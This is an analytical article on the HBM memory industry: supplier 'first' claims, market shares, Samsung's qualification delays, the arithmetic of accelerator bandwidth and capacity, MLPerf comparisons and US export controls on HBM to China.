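SK hynix made the HBM2E claim in October 2021, when it announced HBM3, but not in July 2020, when it announced the start of HBM2E production. Samsung had announced HBM2E first, as *SK Hynix Announces 3.6 Gbps HBM2E Memory For 2020* (Smith, 2019) noted. In February 2020, Samsung launched its version, Flashbolt, and expected volume production to begin in the first half of the year (Samsung, 2020). If Samsung kept to that schedule, it started at least two days before SK hynix's July announcement. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Preps Mass Production of Flashbolt HBM2E DRAM* called Samsung the first to announce mass production, but production had not yet begun.

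Smith (2020), in *SK Hynix*, credited Samsung with shipping HBM2E first and gave the original A100 as an example. That example was wrong. Smith's article on the A100 80GB, published four months later, lists the original with HBM2, and TechInsights' *Samsung K4C8E1K6MX 2nd Gen. 8 Gb HBM2 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* describes a Samsung HBM2 die from an A100. Samsung's schedule still makes it more likely than not that it shipped first, but a schedule is a forecast, which is weaker evidence than a shipment. By November, Smith wrote only that both companies had started mass production earlier that year.

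SK hynix called its HBM3E the industry's first in March 2024, although Micron had announced in February that it was producing HBM3E for the H200. Shilov (2024), in *SK Hynix Starts Mass Production of HBM3E*, described SK hynix as the second to announce. Choi also mentioned Micron's announcement but cited unnamed sources who still considered SK hynix the first. SK hynix may have been counting from a different milestone, such as delivery to a customer.

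Samsung and SK hynix can both claim to have led on 12-high HBM3E, depending on the milestone. KED Global's *SK Hynix mass-produces 12-layer HBM3E for Q4 shipment* (2024) notes that Samsung had unveiled a 36 GB version about half a year before July 2024. SK hynix began mass production that September, which it called a world first.

SK hynix also said that September that it was the only company to have developed and supplied every generation from the first HBM to HBM3E. This is a safer claim because it doesn't depend on which company started a few weeks earlier.

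Being first helped SK hynix most with HBM3. Tom's Hardware's *SK Hynix Kicks Off HBM3 Mass Production, Ships to Nvidia* predicted in June 2022 that SK hynix would be the only supplier for a while and could charge a hefty premium. Samsung first delivered HBM3 to Nvidia, in small quantities, about a year and a half later. SK hynix had no comparable period as the only supplier of HBM2E, which Samsung also began mass-producing in 2020, or of HBM3E, which Micron announced first.

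### Shares of HBM3 and shares of all HBM

SK hynix had a much larger lead in HBM3 than in HBM overall. TrendForce estimated that in 2022 the company had 50% of the market for all HBM, Samsung 40% and Micron 10%, according to TechPowerUp's *HBM Supply Leader SK Hynix's Market Share to Exceed 50% in 2023*. TrendForce expected SK hynix's share to reach 53% in 2023. SK hynix was the only company mass-producing HBM3 at the time, while its rivals sold older generations, so its share of HBM3 was close to 100%.

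Some reports confuse SK hynix's share of HBM3 with its share of all HBM. Choi wrote in March 2024 that SK hynix dominated the global HBM market with a 90% share. This is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's 53%, or with another TrendForce estimate in the same article, which gave Samsung and SK hynix the same HBM production capacity in 2023, 45,000 units per month each. With equal capacity, a nine-to-one split in sales would have left most of Samsung's capacity unused. A 90% share is plausible for HBM3 alone, because SK hynix was the main supplier for the H100 and Samsung had only just started.

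The HBM3 figure better reflects how much Nvidia depended on SK hynix during the H100's run. The share of all HBM is a better guide to the size of the two companies' businesses.

### What slow qualification cost Samsung

Samsung had the capacity to compete in HBM3E but lacked Nvidia's approval. On 31 July 2024, Kim Jae-june, an executive vice president in its memory business, told investors that Samsung had delivered samples of 8-high HBM3E to key customers early in the previous quarter. Kim said that the qualification test was "underway without any issues" (Hwang and Kim, 2024, *Samsung set to ship HBM3E chips in H2 after strong H1*). Samsung expected to be ready to ship in the second half of the year.

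SK hynix had been delivering HBM3E for four months by then. It had started about seven months after announcing that a customer was testing the memory. Even if Samsung had moved from the samples Kim described to deliveries at the same pace, it would have started delivering around November 2024, when SK hynix was already making the 12-high version.

Samsung replaced the head of its chip business in May 2024. KED Global linked the change to an "HBM crisis" in a headline. In July, Samsung set up a dedicated HBM team.

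Suppliers that were late in 2024 stood to lose sales in a fast-growing market. TrendForce, cited by Choi, forecast that HBM would rise from 8.4% of all DRAM revenue in 2023 to 20.1% in 2024, while total DRAM revenue grew by 62.3% to $84.2 billion. These figures imply about $4.4 billion of HBM revenue in 2023 and $16.9 billion in 2024, nearly four times as much. Samsung was also expanding quickly to meet the demand, and TrendForce expected its capacity to reach 130,000 units per month by the end of 2024, slightly more than SK hynix's 120,000 to 125,000.

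Samsung could still use those production lines without Nvidia's approval, because it could sell HBM3 to AMD and older memory to others. It stood to lose sales of the newest product to the most important customer, but these figures are not enough to calculate the revenue from those sales.

Micron, the smallest of the three makers, took some of the available business. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a 12-high Micron HBM3E stack taken from a Blackwell Ultra accelerator, so SK hynix was not the only supplier for that product. Samsung's setback was temporary, and by 2026 Nvidia was ordering HBM4 from both Samsung and SK hynix.

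### The move to HBM4

SK hynix sent customers its first 12-high HBM4 samples in March 2025 (SK hynix, 2025). It aimed to complete preparations for mass production in the second half of that year, a looser target than starting production. Volume shipments to Nvidia reportedly began in late June 2026, about 15 months after the samples, compared with about seven months for HBM3E. The longer wait is not surprising because HBM4 was a bigger change than HBM3E.

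The next product, HBM4E, was already in testing when those shipments began. SK hynix sent out samples of a 48 GB, 12-high stack in June 2026.

In October 2026, SK hynix forecast that HBM4 would overtake HBM3E in both shipments and revenue in the fourth quarter. If the forecast is right, HBM3E outsold HBM4 until the autumn of 2026, two and a half years after SK hynix began making HBM3E in volume.

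## What each generation gave AI accelerators

Nvidia runs the memory in its accelerators below SK hynix's advertised maximum speed. The A100 80GB comes closest, at 3.2 Gb/s per pin against a maximum of 3.6 Gb/s. Estimating an accelerator's bandwidth from SK hynix's announcements therefore gives a figure 13% too high for the A100 80GB and almost 50% too high for the H200.

### Five accelerators compared

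| Accelerator | Memory | Stacks | Capacity | Bandwidth | Pin rate in use | SK hynix's top pin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 80GB | HBM2E, 8-high | 5 | 80 GB | 2,039 GB/s | 3.2 Gb/s | 3.6 Gb/s |
| H100 (SXM) | HBM3, 8-high | 5 | 80 GB | about 3,350 GB/s | 5.2 Gb/s | 6.4 Gb/s |
| H200 | HBM3E, 8-high | 6 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | 6.25 Gb/s | 9.2 Gb/s |
| B200 | HBM3E, 8-high | 8 | 192 GB | about 8,000 GB/s | 7.8 Gb/s | 9.2 Gb/s |
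| B300 | HBM3E, 12-high | 8 | 288 GB | about 8,000 GB/s | 7.8 Gb/s | 9.6 Gb/s |

The pin rates in use can be calculated from the total bandwidth and the number of stacks. NVIDIA's *A100 datasheet* lists the A100's memory capacity and bandwidth. NVIDIA lists the H200 at 141 GB and 4.8 TB/s, 76% more memory and 43% more bandwidth than the H100, according to Fierce Electronics' *Nvidia, Intel tout marks in MLPerf benchmarks running Llama 2 70B*.

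The stack counts for the H100 and H200 follow from their capacities. Five 16 GB stacks make 80 GB, and six 24 GB stacks make 144 GB, slightly more than the H200's 141 GB of usable memory. For the B200 and B300, the table shows the full capacity of eight stacks, so the usable capacity may be a little lower. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hopper H200 breaks MLPerf benchmark record with TensorRT* describes the H200's 24 GB stacks as 12-high, but SK hynix's 24 GB HBM3E has eight dies.

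The H100 has the same memory capacity as the A100 80GB, because both have five 16 GB stacks, but its memory bandwidth is 64% higher. The B300 has 50% more capacity than the B200 and about the same bandwidth.

The H200 runs its HBM3E at 6.25 Gb/s per pin, slower than the 6.4 Gb/s that SK hynix advertised for HBM3. At the advertised speed, six 12-high HBM3 stacks would have given the H200 the same capacity and slightly more bandwidth. But Nvidia had run HBM3 at only 5.2 Gb/s in the H100. HBM3E let Nvidia run the memory faster while staying far below its limit, with only eight dies per stack.

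Nvidia probably also wants a speed that every supplier can reach, since it buys HBM3E from Micron as well as SK hynix. The lower figures SK hynix showed at Hot Chips in 2026, 5.6 Gb/s for HBM3 and 8 Gb/s for HBM3E, are much closer to the speeds the H100 and Blackwell accelerators use.

Some of the growth in bandwidth came from adding stacks. The H200 has 43% more bandwidth than the H100, but its pins are only 19% faster, and the rest comes from a sixth stack. Bandwidth rose 3.9-fold from the A100 80GB to the B300, with faster pins contributing a factor of about 2.5 and three extra stacks a factor of 1.6.

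### How bandwidth limits text generation

For a single user, a model can't produce tokens faster than the processor can read its weights. In SK hynix's example of a 70-billion-parameter model, four 12-high HBM3E stacks deliver 4,915 GB per second, enough to read the 140 GB of weights 35 times per second. The example assumes 9.6 Gb/s per pin. At the B300's 7.8 Gb/s, the processor could read them about 29 times per second. Four 36 GB stacks hold 144 GB, so the weights would leave only 4 GB for the KV cache.

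Serving many users in one batch raises that ceiling, but the arithmetic grows with the batch and eventually takes longer than reading the weights. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and needs two operations per user, a multiplication and an addition, or one operation per byte for each user. The A100 80GB can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations and read 2.039 trillion bytes per second, or 153 operations per byte. Memory is therefore the limit up to a batch of about 153 users, and arithmetic is the limit above that. The A100 40GB, which has the same processor but slower memory, needs a batch of about 200 to keep its arithmetic units busy.

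This estimate leaves out the KV cache, which often stops an operator from reaching such a large batch. Llama 2 70B, an earlier Meta model of the same size, has 80 layers, each of which stores two sets of 8 × 128 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, that comes to 327,680 bytes per token. A batch of 153 conversations of 2,000 tokens each would need about 100 GB for the KV cache alone, more than the A100 80GB's entire memory. More capacity can therefore raise an accelerator's total output even when its bandwidth stays the same, because the operator can serve more users each time the accelerator reads the weights.

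Lower precision helps with both limits. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 shrinks a 70-billion-parameter model to 70 GB, so a processor could read it from SK hynix's four stacks 70 times per second, with about half their capacity left for conversations. The batch size at which arithmetic becomes the bottleneck on an A100 stays the same, because the A100 also does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast. Rounding the weights can make the model less accurate.

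### The A100 with 40 GB and with 80 GB

The two versions of Nvidia's A100 are a better test of memory's effect than accelerators from different generations, whose processors also differ. Smith lists the same number of cores, 1.41 GHz clock speed and 400 W power limit for both. Both have six memory stacks, with one disabled so that Nvidia could still sell packages with a faulty stack. The 80GB version differs only in its memory, which has twice the capacity and 31% more bandwidth. The extra bandwidth comes entirely from faster pins. Smith put the increase at 25%, which is what the rounded figures of 1.6 and 2.0 TB/s give.

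If speed were all that mattered, no program should gain more than 31%. Some of Nvidia's results are far above that:

| Task | A100 40GB | A100 80GB | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a recommender model | 16 accelerators | 8 accelerators | 80GB version close to 1.5 times as fast |
| Retail data analysis, 10 TB | 96 accelerators | 48 accelerators | About the same |
| Materials simulation, 1.6 TB | 40 accelerators | 20 accelerators | About the same |

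In the recommender test, half as many accelerators did the work almost 1.5 times as fast, so each did nearly three times as much. This matches the "up to 3x" in NVIDIA's launch announcement. Faster memory explains a factor of at most 1.31, leaving a factor of about 2.3 for greater capacity.

Greater capacity helped because the accelerators needed to exchange less data. The recommender model has huge tables of users and products that must be spread over several accelerators. Sixteen 40 GB accelerators and eight 80 GB ones both total 640 GB, but the eight fit in one server. NVIDIA says an accelerator's link to others in the same server is nearly ten times as fast as the fastest network between servers. The other two tests show a roughly twofold gain per accelerator, again more than bandwidth alone can provide.

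One of Nvidia's examples is harder to interpret. The A100 can be split into as many as seven independent parts, each with 5 GB of memory in the 40GB version and 10 GB in the 80GB version. On a speech recognition model, a 10 GB part had 1.25 times the throughput of a 5 GB part, which Nvidia attributed to larger batches. But bandwidth had also risen by 31%, so faster memory could have produced the whole gain.

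Nvidia chose all these results for a product launch. They show how much the memory can help when a task suits it, so a typical customer should expect less. The extra capacity doesn't help a task that already fits in 40 GB, and the extra bandwidth doesn't help one limited by arithmetic speed.

### The H100 and the H200

The H200 has the same processor design as the H100 but uses HBM3E, and it fits into servers built for the H100. The best public comparison is MLPerf Inference, a benchmark suite in which companies run the same models under common rules. Its March 2024 round was the first to include Llama 2 70B. All requests are available from the start in the "offline" test, while in the "server" test they arrive over time and the system must answer each one within a time limit.

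| Round | Accelerators | Power limit of each | Server | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 8 H100 | 700 W | 20,556 tokens/s | 21,806 tokens/s |
| March 2024 | 8 H200 | 1,000 W | 29,526 tokens/s | 31,712 tokens/s |
| August 2024 | 8 H200 | 1,000 W | 32,790 tokens/s | 34,864 tokens/s |

TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new Hopper H200 AI GPU tested* reported the March figures, and NVIDIA published the August figures. The totals are for eight accelerators, although press reports sometimes presented them as the speed of a single accelerator.

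In March, the H200 was 44% faster than the H100 in the server test and 45% faster offline. These gains are close to the 43% increase in memory bandwidth only by coincidence, because Nvidia had also given the H200s special cooling and raised their power limit from 700 to 1,000 W, which let the processors work faster. At the H100's 700 W, the H200 was at most 28% faster. The higher power limit added another 11% in the server test and 14% offline.

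The 28% is the better estimate of how much the new memory improved this model's performance. It is lower than the rise in bandwidth because memory stopped being the bottleneck. NVIDIA says that arithmetic, rather than memory or communication, limited the H200 on this test. More power still improves performance after extra bandwidth stops helping.

Capacity and bandwidth both contributed to the gain. With 8-bit weights, Llama 2 70B takes up 70 of the H100's 80 GB, which leaves about 10 GB for conversation data. For the best results on the H100, Nvidia had to split the model over several accelerators, which then spent time exchanging data. A single H200 has room for the whole model and about 71 GB of conversation data. Its higher bandwidth also shortened the steps in which the processor had been waiting for data. Nvidia doesn't give separate figures for the two effects.

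Another Nvidia result suggests that fitting the model into one accelerator matters a great deal. The company made Llama 2 70B 37% smaller by removing some of its weights, so that the model and its KV cache fitted into a single H100. Offline throughput rose by 33% on the same hardware, more than the H200's gain at equal power. This result doesn't isolate the effect of fitting into one accelerator, though, because removing weights also reduces the arithmetic, and the smaller model gave shorter answers.

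These results are for many users at once. An H200 can read 70 GB of weights at most 69 times per second, yet each one produced almost 4,000 tokens per second in the offline test. If the weights were 8-bit, each H200 must have been processing at least 58 requests at a time. A single user alone on the accelerator would be much closer to the memory bandwidth limit and could gain up to the full 43% from the H200, provided the model fits into one H100.

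Software can change the results as much as new memory does. The H200's offline throughput rose by 10% between March and August 2024 at the same power limit. AIwire (2025) reported that better software had increased the H100's throughput on Llama 2 70B 1.5-fold within a year. That gain is larger than the H200's 45% lead in March 2024. A fair comparison of two accelerators therefore needs results from the same round.

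Nvidia's figures for Blackwell are even weaker evidence of what the memory contributed. AIwire reported that the GB200 NVL72, a system of 72 Blackwell accelerators, had up to 30 times the throughput of an H200 system on Llama 3.1 405B, a larger Meta model. But the H200 system had only eight accelerators, so the gain per accelerator was about 3.3-fold, while memory bandwidth per accelerator rose 1.7-fold. The processor and the links between accelerators had also changed, and the result does not separate their effects from that of the memory.

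### US export rules

HBM matters enough to accelerators that the United States restricts its sale to China separately. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) puts HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip and reports that Huawei, a Chinese company that designs its own accelerators, mainly uses stockpiled HBM from Samsung and, to a lesser extent, SK hynix.

The restriction dates from December 2024 and covers memory made abroad with American technology, so it applies to SK hynix's Korean factories. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, sets the limit by "memory bandwidth density", a stack's bandwidth divided by its area. Any stack above 2 GB per second per square millimetre needs a licence to be sent to China, Macau and other countries under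 a US arms embargo. The bureau normally refuses licences to companies based in those countries. It chose density over bandwidth alone so that chipmakers couldn't avoid the rule by using more, smaller stacks.

The rule doesn't list the areas of actual stacks, as The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* pointed out. At roughly 110 square millimetres per stack, HBM2E provides 460.8 ÷ 110 = 4.2 GB per second per square millimetre, HBM3 provides 7.4 and HBM3E about 11. All three are far above the limit, so the rule treats them alike. The exact area hardly matters, because an HBM2E stack would have to be more than twice as large to fall below the limit. The bureau noted that all HBM then in production exceeded it.

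An exception covers some sales of memory below 3.3 GB per second per square millimetre, under strict conditions on who buys and packages it. HBM2E also exceeds this limit. The older HBM2 in the A100 40GB would come to about 2.8, assuming the same area, so the exception seems to fit HBM2 and nothing newer.

The limit applies only to memory sold on its own. HBM packaged with a processor that does the main work is covered by the rules for the processor instead. According to Grunewald and Akula, several Taiwanese companies reportedly exploited this by loosely attaching Samsung HBM to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove the memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes this has since stopped.

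In January 2026, the US government relaxed its rules for exporting some complete accelerators to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider exports case by case if an accelerator has less than 6,500 GB per second of total memory bandwidth and stays below a limit on processing power. The exporter must also meet conditions such as independent testing in the United States. The H200 qualifies with 4,800 GB per second, while the B200 and B300 have too much bandwidth. A Chinese company may therefore be able to buy six HBM3E stacks inside an H200, even though officials would almost certainly refuse to let it buy the same stacks on their own.

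A further rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It restricts exports of accelerators to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and the other embargoed countries. It also requires licences for accelerators going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the data-centre restriction doesn't cover HBM sold on its own.
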